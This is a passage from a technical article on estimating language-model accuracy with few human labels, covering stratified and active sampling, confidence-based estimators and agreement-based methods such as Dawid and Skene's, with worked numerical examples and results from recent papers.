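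Uneven quotas can reduce the variance further. In the example, nearly every answer in the top group is right, so the team needs fewer than 20 grades there. The best rule, Neyman allocation, sets each group's number of grades in proportion to its size times its standard deviation, as in the last column of the table. This would reduce the remaining variance by 17%. The team must then apply the population weights from step 4, because a simple average of those 200 grades would be about 71%, nine points too low.

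The team doesn't know the standard deviations before grading, so Liu and colleagues estimated them from the judge's probabilities. Compared with quotas proportional to group size, this reduced the squared error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, with changes ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. For the system with the largest reduction, all the answers within each of the five lowest groups had the same human verdict, so taking labels from those groups added no error. For the system with the largest increase, the judge was almost certain about the top group, so that group's quota fell from 25 labels to 5, even though people had rejected 23% of its answers.

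Overconfident scores are therefore a problem here. Making the judge's probabilities less extreme before setting the quotas reduced the squared error in 20 of 27 cases, mostly by moving the quotas back towards equal treatment.

### When earlier labels decide the next ones

The team could instead grade a few answers first, see which groups vary most, and spend the remaining grades there. This can bias a simple average. Suppose 90% of the answers in one group are right. The experts grade ten and stop if all ten are right. Otherwise they grade 30 more. Over many repetitions, the group's average score would be 92.6%, because a perfect first ten becomes the final score, while any lower first score is averaged with 30 more grades.

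Liu and colleagues found this problem in their tests. They used at least a fifth of the labels in a first round, then set the final quotas halfway between quotas based on those labels and quotas based on the judge's scores. For 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, this gave a lower squared error than quotas based on the judge's scores alone. On the preference data, it did so in only one of eight cases. For the question-answering systems, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 88.09–93.54% of the time.

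An unbiased alternative counts the first-round answers as they are and uses only the later labels to estimate the rest, but it is less precise. When quotas were based fully on the first round, its squared error was higher than that of ordinary stratified sampling for all 19 systems, while the biased average had a lower error than stratified sampling for 14 of them.

### Active testing

Active testing chooses answers to label one at a time. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) uses a second model, called a surrogate, to estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong. The method then picks the next answer at random, favoring those more likely to be wrong, and can update the surrogate after each label. A simple average would make the model being tested look worse than it is, because the sample has too many answers that are likely to be wrong. To correct for this, the method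 gives less weight to answers that had a higher chance of selection.

If the team grades n of its A answers, the weight of the m-th one is

weight = 1 + (A − n) / (A − m) × (1 / ((A − m + 1) × q) − 1)

where q is the probability with which the team picked that answer from those still ungraded. If every remaining answer is equally likely, the weight is 1. With A = 5,000 and n = 200, a first answer with three times the usual chance gets a weight of 0.36, and one with a third of the usual chance gets 2.92. The weighted average is unbiased even though earlier labels influence the odds. But the team has to pick by chance, record the odds and leave every answer some chance. If it simply grades the 200 answers with the lowest judge scores, it has no odds to correct with.

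*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that the weights also add variance. An answer with a twentieth of the usual chance of being picked counts about 19 times if it is picked first. A single mistake among the answers that looked safe can then change the estimate substantially.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the method's computation enough to use it on large models. Its surrogate learns from a few labelled examples in its prompt, is not updated afterwards, and can be much smaller than the model under test. On four text-classification tasks, the typical error of the estimates was 32% lower than with random sampling. One large surrogate did badly on a set of film reviews that contained many wrong labels. A likely reason is that the surrogate's predictions for the mislabelled reviews were confident,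 so these reviews were unlikely to be selected and had large weights when they were.

These comparisons used random sampling as the baseline, which is easier to beat than stratified sampling. Liu and colleagues tested a recent active method, RobustASI, on the 19 question-answering systems. It beat a version of itself with equal selection odds on 18 of them, but beat ordinary stratified sampling on only four. It also exceeded its label budget in about 48% of runs. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines the reweighting with a PPI-style correction and remains unbiased, but it should also be judged against stratified sampling.

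Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *AcTracer*, group questions by the model's internal activity as it reads them, which requires access to the model's internals but no judge. They label more answers from groups whose earlier labels varied, and report more accurate estimates than rival methods on seven datasets. However, they take a simple average within each group, so their estimates can have the same bias as in the two-round example.

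### Choosing which models to compare

Websites such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) choose which two models to show each voter, often favouring pairs with similar scores or new models with few votes. Rankings still remain uncertain. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a snapshot of Arena's mathematics ranking from October 2026 in which the top model could have had any rank from 1 to 29.

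Choosing pairs unevenly can also distort the ranking. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, each language model has a score, and the difference between two scores determines how often one beats the other. Real preferences may not fit this assumption. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, all three get the same score. If most votes compare A with B, the ranking becomes A, C, B. If most compare B with C, it becomes B, A, C. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would not correct these rankings.

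The fix is again to divide each vote's weight by the probability of choosing that pair, so that every pair counts equally. Sargent and colleagues combine this with a judge's predictions on prompts that nobody has voted on. In synthetic experiments, their method cost up to 53% less for the same precision. They also prove that unless the judge is perfect, the website must keep choosing every pair some of the time.

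### Which choice suits which goal

To measure its model's accuracy, the team should use stratified sampling, with each group's quota proportional to its size. Liu and colleagues recommend this as the starting point for a team with no relevant past labels, using five to ten groups, or fewer if labels are very scarce. The top groups can still make the error bar too narrow. In the example, 20 graded answers from the top group would all be correct 82% of the time, and the group's estimated variance would then be zero.

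More accurate estimates for individual models do not guarantee a better ranking. With 250 labels for each of the 19 question-answering systems, uneven quotas based on judge scores gave a lower squared error than proportional quotas for 13 systems. But they identified the best system in 97.2% of runs, compared with 99.1% for proportional quotas. With 100 labels per system, the chance of picking the wrong system as best was 14.2% with uneven quotas and 10.1% with proportional quotas.

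Part of the reason is that uneven quotas gave the systems less similar sets of questions. When two systems answer the same questions, much of the error in comparing them cancels. The reduced cancellation accounted for about 80% of the increase in the average variance of the differences between systems.

To compare its new model with the old one on shared questions, the team can sort the questions by the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers, then sample from each part of the list. A benchmark subset that is slightly too easy distorts a ranking less than an absolute score, because it tends to raise all the scores together.

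A different sample may be best for checking the judge itself. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues report that choosing which items people label, instead of sampling at random, made estimates of a judge's agreement with those people up to 41% more precise.

To find where a model fails, evaluators need either labels spread evenly across topics or as many mistakes as possible. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) estimates accuracy by topic, applying a separate PPI-style correction within each one and using several signals, such as judge scores and the model's stated confidence. On eight benchmarks, the gain in efficiency ranged from 2.73 to 11.03 times. By the paper's formula, a gain of 11 requires signals that account for about 90% of the variation in correctness, which is unlikely when the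 model is as capable as its judge.

To collect mistakes, the team can grade the answers with the lowest judge scores. In the example, 65% of the answers in the bottom two groups are wrong, so 200 grades there would find about 130 mistakes, compared with about 40 in a random sample. However, those grades would not measure overall accuracy, and they would miss mistakes that the judge scores highly. As a compromise, the team can spread 150 grades evenly over the ten groups and put the other 50 in the bottom two. It would find about 62 mistakes, and the 150 grades alone would estimate overall accuracy with a standard error of 2.6 points, slightly lower than with 200 random grades.

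## Estimating accuracy from a model's own confidence

Every estimate so far has needed experts, an answer key or another model to grade the answers. A model's own confidence is easier to get. A language model assigns a probability to each word it writes, and the team can also prompt it to state its confidence in an answer. If those figures matched the model's accuracy on average, the team could estimate accuracy from all 5,000 answers without an expert reading any of them.

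### When average confidence equals accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, for example, 70% are right. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) writes this as

E[Z | C] = C

where C is the confidence in an answer, and Z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Averaging both sides over all the answers shows that the average of Z, which is the accuracy, equals the average confidence.

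Here are two models that give the same ten answers, eight of them right:

| Question | Answer | Confidence, calibrated model | Confidence, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | Right | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | Right | 90% | 98% |
| 4 | Right | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | Right | 90% | 98% |
| 6 | Right | 85% | 97% |
| 7 | Right | 80% | 95% |
| 8 | Wrong | 70% | 92% |
| 9 | Right | 60% | 88% |
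| 10 | Wrong | 45% | 86% |
| Average | 80% right | 80% | 95% |

The first model's average confidence matches its accuracy, but the second's is 15 points too high. The last column alone can't show this error, because a model that was 95% accurate could produce the same ten figures.

The exact match in the first case is partly luck. With ten questions, a calibrated model's accuracy would typically differ from its average confidence by about 12 points. With 5,000 similar questions, the difference would be about half a point, so a calibrated model's average confidence would estimate accuracy much more precisely than the team's 200 expert grades, which have a standard error of 2.8 points.

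This method also needs a sensible measure of confidence. For a multiple-choice question, testers can take the probability that the model gives to its chosen option and divide it by the total for all the options. Confidence is harder to measure for free text, because multiplying the probabilities of all the words gives the probability of that exact wording, which can be tiny for a right answer that the model could have phrased in many ways.

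### A threshold fitted elsewhere

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) corrects for overconfidence with a method called average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses labelled questions from another source. If the model gets 700 of 1,000 such questions right, ATC sets a threshold that the confidence scores of 700 answers exceed, regardless of whether those answers are correct. The estimated accuracy on new questions is the share of answers with confidence above that threshold.

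If the threshold is 90%, eight of the overconfident model's ten confidence figures exceed it, so the estimated accuracy is 80%, which is correct. One of those eight answers is wrong (question 8), and one right answer falls below the threshold (question 9), but the two errors cancel. ATC relies on such errors still cancelling when the questions change. In tests on a range of datasets, mostly of images, its estimation errors were two to four times smaller than those of earlier methods.

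### Semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and see how much the meaning of its answers varies. Semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If p is the share of answers in a group, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

where the sum runs over the groups. If all ten answers mean the same, the entropy is 0. If they split seven, two and one, it is 0.80, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. A higher value suggests that the model is less sure and more likely to be wrong. But an entropy of 0.80 is not a probability, so the team would need labelled answers to convert it into one. It would also have to generate 50,000 answers instead of 5,000.

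Researchers usually evaluate such scores by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested semantic entropy on three sets of factual questions, with ten samples per question. The average AUROC was 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.71 for Mistral 7B. Simple measures based on answer length often did as well.

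The same experiments show that testing a confidence score also requires good labels. Many earlier studies had counted an answer as right if it shared enough words with a reference. Under that rule, perplexity, a score based on word probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral's answers to one set of questions. The AUROC fell to 0.58 when a model judge instead compared the meaning of the answers with the reference.

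### A second model that reads the confidence profile

Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, gave an early result for language models. They accepted that confidence might be wrong and trained a second model, called a meta-model, to learn how it was wrong. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the language model on many labelled datasets and record its accuracy and its confidence in each answer.
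2. For each dataset, sort the confidence figures and keep evenly spaced points from the list, such as every fifth percentile. This list is the dataset's confidence profile.
3. Train the meta-model to predict accuracy from the profile.
4. Compute the profile of a new, unlabelled dataset and read off the predicted accuracy.

Fu and colleagues ran experiments with four language models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and three collections of question-answering tasks, for a total of 12 settings. They tested the meta-model only on datasets that were not in its training data. Its average error ranged from 2.5 points in the best setting to 11 in the worst. They calculated that an average of 40 labelled examples from each new task would have given a similar error.

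That average depends heavily on two settings in which the meta-model was worth 128 labels. In the other ten, it was worth between 8 and 32, with an average of 22. These figures are for whichever of three kinds of meta-model did best in each setting, and a team with no labels could not know which one that would be.

No method was reliable in every setting. The meta-model beat all the simpler methods in eight of the twelve settings. In three of the other four, the best estimate for a new dataset was the average accuracy on the old ones, which ignores confidence. ATC did very badly, with errors of 20 to 38 points, probably because Fu and colleagues had to fit its threshold on tasks other than the one they tested. The meta-model was also poor at comparing prompts. Choosing the prompt with the highest predicted accuracy achieved only about 16% of the gain from choosing the best prompt.

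### Twelve methods on ten datasets

*On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents AEBench, a larger comparison of 12 methods on ten datasets. Seven of the datasets are classification tasks, and three involve answering questions from a text. The main results are for one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. In the first round, the labelled data and the test data came from the same dataset.

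Each method's error can be converted into an equivalent number of random labels. With n random labels, the average error of a plain estimate is about 0.8 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n), where θ is the true accuracy. Averaged over the accuracies of the ten datasets, this is 0.348/√n, so a method with a given error is about as accurate as a plain estimate from (0.348/error)² labels.

| Method | Average error | Worth in labels |
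|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 28.7 points | 1 or 2 |
| Average confidence after rescaling | 19.2 points | 3 |
| ATC | 4.4 points | 63 |
| Average accuracy on the labelled data | 3.50 points | 99 |
| Best single measure of uncertainty | 3.40 points | 105 |
| Best combination of measures | 3.36 points | 107 |

The winning method used linear regression to predict accuracy from three measures of how the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. It beat the method in the fourth row by only 0.14 points. That method assumes that the model will do as well on the new questions as on the labelled ones, without using the test answers.

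The errors may also be close to the smallest possible. An average over thousands of labelled questions from the same dataset should be within about a point of θ. Chance alone would produce an error of 3.5 points if each test score came from only about 100 questions. If the test sets were that small, no method could have done much better, and this round can't show whether confidence adds anything. The label counts in the lower rows would then mostly reflect the size of the test sets.

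Overconfidence can't fully explain why average confidence did poorly, although Hu and colleagues blame it for the result. On SQuAD, one of the datasets that supply a text with each question, the model scored 94.4% and its average confidence was off by 67.7 points. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, it must have been far too low. For these tasks, confidence was the log-probability of the whole answer mapped to a range from 0 to 1, and there is no reason to expect that number to match accuracy. On the seven classification tasks, average confidence was off by about 20 points, and rescaling reduced the error to about 6, an improvement that is hidden in the overall average.

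In the second round, Hu and colleagues fitted each method on one dataset and tested it on another. The error stayed below 4 points when both datasets were reviews. But when they fitted the methods on commonsense questions and tested them on summaries, even the best method, chosen with hindsight, was off by 25 points, about as much as an estimate from two labeled examples would be.

### Reading the model's internal activity

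Some methods look inside the model for signs of a mistake that don't show in its output. Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Circe*, start from the way a language model processes text. It passes each word through a stack of layers. In each layer, one part (attention) brings in information from other words and another (the feed-forward network) transforms the result. Circe combines three signals:

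- how closely the changes made by attention in one layer line up with the changes they cause in the feed-forward networks of the next few layers;
- how far, and through what angles, the model's internal representation of the answer moves from layer to layer;
- how probable the words of the answer were.

The first signal measures the cosine similarity between the change that the attention update makes to each feed-forward network's output and earlier attention updates. This similarity tended to be higher for correct answers. Miao and colleagues tested the combined score on six benchmarks, using five open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.77 in mathematics, 0.70 in reasoning and 0.66 in knowledge. Perplexity scored 0.64, 0.57 and 0.58 respectively, and the models' stated confidence scored between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

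Circe needs only one answer per question and adds about 18% to the time it takes to write one. It does need some labels to choose how much weight each signal gets, and Miao and colleagues used a fifth of the questions for this. Nearly all the weight for internal signals went to the alignment signal on knowledge questions and to the movement signal on reasoning questions, so a team with a new kind of question and no labels wouldn't know which to use. Circe also doesn't work on a model whose developer keeps its internal activity private.

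### Ranking answers is not measuring accuracy

A good AUROC shows that a score tends to put right answers above wrong ones. It doesn't show how many of them are right.

In the ten-question table, pairing each of the eight right answers with each of the two wrong ones gives 16 pairs. Both models give the right answer more confidence in 15 of them, so both have an AUROC of 0.94. Yet average confidence matches the accuracy of one model and is off by 15 points for the other. AUROC depends only on the order of the answers when sorted by confidence, which is the same for both models. Even with an AUROC of 1, where every right answer ranks above every wrong one, the team couldn't tell from the ranking where the right answers end.

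Miao and colleagues' results show the same thing with real models. Across the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy ranged from 6.9% to 95.3%, and Circe's AUROC did not systematically decline towards either end. They count this as a strength, which it is for ranking, but it also means that the AUROC can't be used to tell whether a model gets 7% or 95% of its answers right.

Estimating accuracy well doesn't guarantee good ranking either. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to decide, before attempting a mathematics problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger model. One version chose to solve 82.4% of the problems and could solve 81.8% of all the problems, so its estimate of its overall ability was almost perfect. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, which is worse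 than choosing "solve" every time.

### Why confidence misleads

Calibration can get worse after a model's first stage of training. That stage rewards the model for giving each possible next word a probability that matches how often the word appears. Developers then train it to produce replies that people prefer, which can push nearly all the probability onto one answer even when that answer is doubtful. Fu and colleagues warned that this later training can seriously damage calibration, but they left out models that had been through it mainly because those models' training data might have included the test questions. For the four models they tested, average confidence on multiple-choice tasks was off by 5 to 13 points. The model in AEBench had been through the later training, and its confidence on classification tasks was off by about 20 points. The datasets differ, so this comparison is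 only suggestive.

A confident misconception is harder to detect. If a model has learned a false date, it may give that date ten times out of ten, and semantic entropy will be zero. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tested two families of models on trivia questions and found that independent answers often repeated the same error, so agreement between them was a poor guide to whether they were right. Stated confidence was more informative, but rewording the request for it without changing the meaning shifted it enough to push answers across a threshold. Different models can share a misconception too, so asking a second model may not expose it.

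The link between confidence and accuracy also changes with the type of question, and a new type can be much harder or easier than the old ones. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports accuracy on six datasets that the researchers had not used to train their confidence score, ranging from 50% on two reading tests to 82% on a test of extracting relations from text. Someone who assumed the overall figure of 65% for each dataset would be wrong by about 10 points on average. A confidence method has to detect these differences from unlabelled answers to be worth using.

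### How often frontier models guess

A model that declines to answer when it doesn't know gives the team a simple confidence signal. If it answered exactly the questions it knew, the share it answered would equal its accuracy. Current models differ greatly in how close they come to doing this.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall and measures what it calls the hallucination rate. This is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. For OpenAI's models at maximum effort, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

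The most accurate model may guess more than others do. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the AA-Omniscience page, 68%, but a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model was wrong on about 22% of the questions and answered about 90% of them. Using that 90% as an estimate of accuracy would overstate it by about 22 points. The same calculation for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had a net score of 54, gives an accuracy of about 59% and an overestimate of about 5 points.

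The tests themselves may be part of the cause. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that a test with no penalty for wrong answers rewards models, and the companies that train them, for attempting every question. When it introduced the AA-Omniscience test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to answer the test's difficult questions incorrectly than correctly.

The change between OpenAI's versions is a problem for any correction learned from labelled data. A meta-model trained on GPT-5.6 Sol would have learned that the model answers almost everything, whether or not it can answer correctly. The successor to GPT-5.6 Sol behaves differently, so the team would have to retrain the meta-model with labels for the new model.

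### Why no method works for every change

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy under every change in the questions without further assumptions. Even perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new unlabelled questions does not determine accuracy on the new questions, unless something also fixes how their correct answers depend on the questions.

A small example shows why. Suppose the team has 1,000 labelled answers from elsewhere, and sorts them by whether the model's confidence was high or low:

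| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Low confidence | 80 | 120 | 200 |

On the new questions, the team sees only that the share of answers in which the model has high confidence has fallen from 80% to 60%. The team wants to estimate the model's accuracy on these questions.

The new questions may include more of the kinds the model tends to get wrong, while accuracy at each confidence level stays the same. High-confidence answers are then still right 90% of the time and low-confidence answers 40%. If 60% of the answers are high-confidence and 40% are low-confidence, overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 70%.

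Or the model may be making more mistakes that look just like its old ones. Then 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones still have high confidence. The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes this, with the model's confidence in place of the judge. The accuracy θ must satisfy 0.9θ + 0.4(1 − θ) = 0.6, so it is 40%.

ATC gives a third estimate. In the old data, 80% of answers were right and 80% had high confidence, so the threshold falls between high and low confidence. The estimate is the share of new answers above that threshold, which is 60%.

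All three estimates use the same data, and more unlabelled answers would not help choose between them. Garg and colleagues argue this using two standard kinds of shift, covariate shift and label shift, and show that a method that is right for one must be wrong for the other. They accept that ATC, like every other method, must fail on some shifts. Its good results show that its assumption often held in the datasets they tested.

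If a medical guideline changes after a model's training ends, answers that were right become wrong. The model still gives the same answers with the same confidence, so no accuracy estimate computed only from its behaviour can detect the change.

### Using confidence with a few labels

Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, point out that users have to test a confidence score on labelled data from their own task before relying on it. They use the same labels to improve the score by training a simple classifier, which combines several confidence scores with how often the model was right on similar questions to predict whether an answer is right. The classifier consistently did better than the scores it was built from.

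If the team has no judge, it can similarly combine its 200 expert grades with the model's confidence, using the confidence either to sort the answers before stratified sampling or as the score that PPI++ corrects. The confidence doesn't need to be calibrated, because the expert grades on randomly chosen answers remove any bias from the estimate.

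## Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

Comparing a model's answers with a second model's can reveal mistakes that the first model made confidently. If the two give different answers, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. With three or more models, the pattern of agreement over many questions can be enough to estimate each model's accuracy, but only if the models make their mistakes independently.

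### Three models and no answer key

Suppose three models answer the same yes/no questions, and a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. Their accuracies are a₁, a₂ and a₃. The first two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

A₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

which rearranges to

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Each of the other pairs gives a similar equation. Multiplying the two equations that involve the first model, and dividing by the one that doesn't, leaves only the first model's accuracy:

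(2a₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

If the agreement rates are 74%, 66% and 62%, the right side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, so the first model is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the other two.

With 5,000 unlabelled questions, the standard error of the 90% accuracy estimate would be about 1.1 points. Grading 200 of that model's answers would give a standard error of 2.1 points, so the unlabelled questions would give a more precise estimate if the models' mistakes were independent.

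The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would make the accuracies 10%, 20% and 30%. Models that bad would agree with each other exactly as often as models with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, because two models that are usually wrong on yes/no questions usually give the same answer. The method therefore has to assume that the models beat chance. With three or more options, this ambiguity disappears if wrong answers are spread evenly across the wrong options, because two models that are both wrong then often choose different answers. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli et al., 2026) proves that agreement then determines every model's accuracy, even if all of them do worse than chance, as long as at least three have accuracies that differ from chance.

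### Dawid and Skene's method

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a general method for any number of raters. It starts from a rough guess, such as the majority vote on each question, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Take the current accuracies as correct, and calculate the probability that each answer to each question is right.
2. Take those probabilities as correct, and set each model's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave.

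In the example, the three models agree with the majority 89%, 85% and 77% of the time, so those are the first estimates. One round of the two steps changes them to 88%, 82% and 72%, and further rounds bring them to 90%, 80% and 70%. Statisticians call this kind of procedure expectation–maximisation, or EM.

The probabilities can differ a lot from a simple vote. Suppose the 90% model answers "yes" and the other two answer "no". If "yes" is right, the chance of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.054. If "no" is right, it is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.056. The two answers are almost tied, although "no" has twice as many votes.

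The full method gives each rater a separate error rate for each true answer, so the team could use it with judges. Three judges would mark all 5,000 answers as right or wrong, and the method would estimate seven unknowns: each judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the model's accuracy. Three right-or-wrong verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate the seven unknowns. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when three or more raters vary in reliability and agree only modestly.

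Rozza and colleagues tested a simpler version, which gives each model a single accuracy, on nine small language models and 1,560 questions. They estimated the accuracies from the models' answers, without labels, and used them to weight the models' votes. The weighted vote was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the best single model and 63.0% for a plain majority vote. Setting the weights from labelled questions gave 76.2%, so estimating them from agreement worked about as well.

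The method's average confidence in its combined answers was 99.1%, 22 points above their actual accuracy, so agreement between the models was not enough to show how accurate those answers were. Part of the excess may come from counting eight samples from each model as eight separate pieces of evidence, but Rozza and colleagues also found that the models agreed on wrong answers more often than independent models would.

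### What shared mistakes do to the estimate

Suppose the three models are still 90%, 80% and 70% accurate, but shared mistakes raise each agreement rate by five points, to 79%, 71% and 67%. The formula now gives accuracies of 92%, 84% and 75%. It still ranks the models correctly, but it overestimates all three, the weakest by the most.

Three agreement rates can't determine three models' accuracies if the models may share mistakes, because shared mistakes add at least a fourth unknown. Rates of 79%, 71% and 67% could come from three models that make mistakes independently, or from three less accurate models that share mistakes. Adding questions wouldn't distinguish these cases, because it would only measure the same three rates more precisely.

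Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often real models make the same mistakes. They used answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the HELM leaderboard, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the wrong answers matched on questions that both got wrong.

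| Leaderboard | Matching wrong answers, average pair | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture gave the same wrong answer more often. But one Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after accounting for company and, where known, architecture and size. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with about five percentage points more agreement. If this pattern holds, the independence assumption becomes less accurate as models improve.

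Wrong answer keys could explain some of that rise, because two models that both give the right answer to a question with a wrong key count as making the same mistake. If 5% of the keys on a set of four-option questions were wrong, two models with completely independent errors would appear to match on 37% of their shared errors if both were 60% accurate, and on 78% if both were 90% accurate. Wrong keys at that rate are unlikely to explain the whole HELM average, though, unless most of the models were very accurate.

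Label errors may also explain much of the correlation in the newest measurements. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses on 400 items from RewardBench, a test for judges. Each was 91% to 93% accurate. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. But three judges with 97% accuracy and independent errors would produce nearly the same figures if 5% of the labels were wrong: an apparent accuracy of 92%, a correlation of 0.59, and joint errors eight times as often as expected. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation, but they report this for ten much weaker judges, whose own mistakes far outnumber any label errors.

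Even unanimous agreement between models can be less reliable than it would be if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each item was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. If models with the same individual accuracy had made errors independently, their unanimous answers would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

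### Asking the same model again

A team with only one judge might try to get extra raters by asking it repeatedly. The value of N verdicts on the same item depends on ρ, here the correlation between two of them among items with the same true answer:

independent verdicts' worth = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, ten verdicts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of verdicts is worth more than two.

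In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) collected ten verdicts from each of seven open models, under three prompts, on 250 answers that people had already graded. For the 150 answers in the easier set, the correlation between a model's verdicts was 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

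They then fitted a method related to Dawid and Skene's that treats the ten verdicts as independent. When a judge passes an answer all ten times, the method estimates that the answer is almost certainly right, although the judge may be repeating the same mistake. The method underestimated the sum of a judge's two error rates in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and answer set, typically by 31 points. Its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers that a judge passes never contained the true value.

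### Modelling the dependence

Zhang and Martinez's revised model gives each answer its own probability of passing, so a plausible wrong answer can pass nine times out of ten without implying that the judge passes most wrong answers. The revision adds one unknown, the correlation, and needs at least five verdicts per answer to estimate it reliably. On the easier set, the new intervals for the share of wrong answers passed contained the true value in 19 of 21 cases. But they were 53 percentage points wide on average, compared with 4 before, mostly because the verdicts provided so little information about that share.

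Estimates of the share of right answers were more accurate when the judge was better. They were off by an average of 2.7 points when Youden's J was above 0.8, 4.6 points when it was between 0.5 and 0.8, and 34 points when it was below 0.2. The team's judge has a J of 0.6, so an estimate from the team's 200 expert grades, with an average error of about 2.3 points, would probably be better than one from ten verdicts on every answer.

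The assumption that judges beat chance also failed where a team would most need it to hold. When Zhang and Martinez removed the reference answers for the harder set, all seven judges passed wrong answers at least as often as right ones. The method can't represent judges like these, and it ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not.

With several different models, one can model their dependence directly. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) does this with Ising models, which include a term for how strongly two judges tend to vote alike. Rozza and colleagues instead added a hidden "lure" for each question, a wrong answer that attracts a whole group of models, but this slightly lowered the accuracy of the combined answers. Adding the right kind of dependence requires knowing which models share mistakes and on what, and unlabelled answers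 provide only indirect evidence of that.

Better weights also do little to make up for judges' lack of independence. Kohli compared the panel with simulated judges that had the same error rates but erred independently. On one set of items, the real panel was 72% accurate and the simulated panel about 94%. Across four datasets, Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between real and simulated panels, even with access to the labels.

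Choosing more varied judges can make their errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues found that six frontier judges were equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and that adding five weaker open models raised this to 3.8. The weaker models make more mistakes, but mostly different ones from the frontier models. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

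### Adding some labels

A few expert grades can reveal shared mistakes that can't be seen from agreement alone. Suppose three judges each pass 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the team's model is 80% accurate. If the judges err independently, they should unanimously pass about 118 of the 200 expert-graded answers, and only about one of those should be wrong. If the experts find eight wrong ones, the judges share mistakes, and the team should not trust an accuracy estimate from their agreement.

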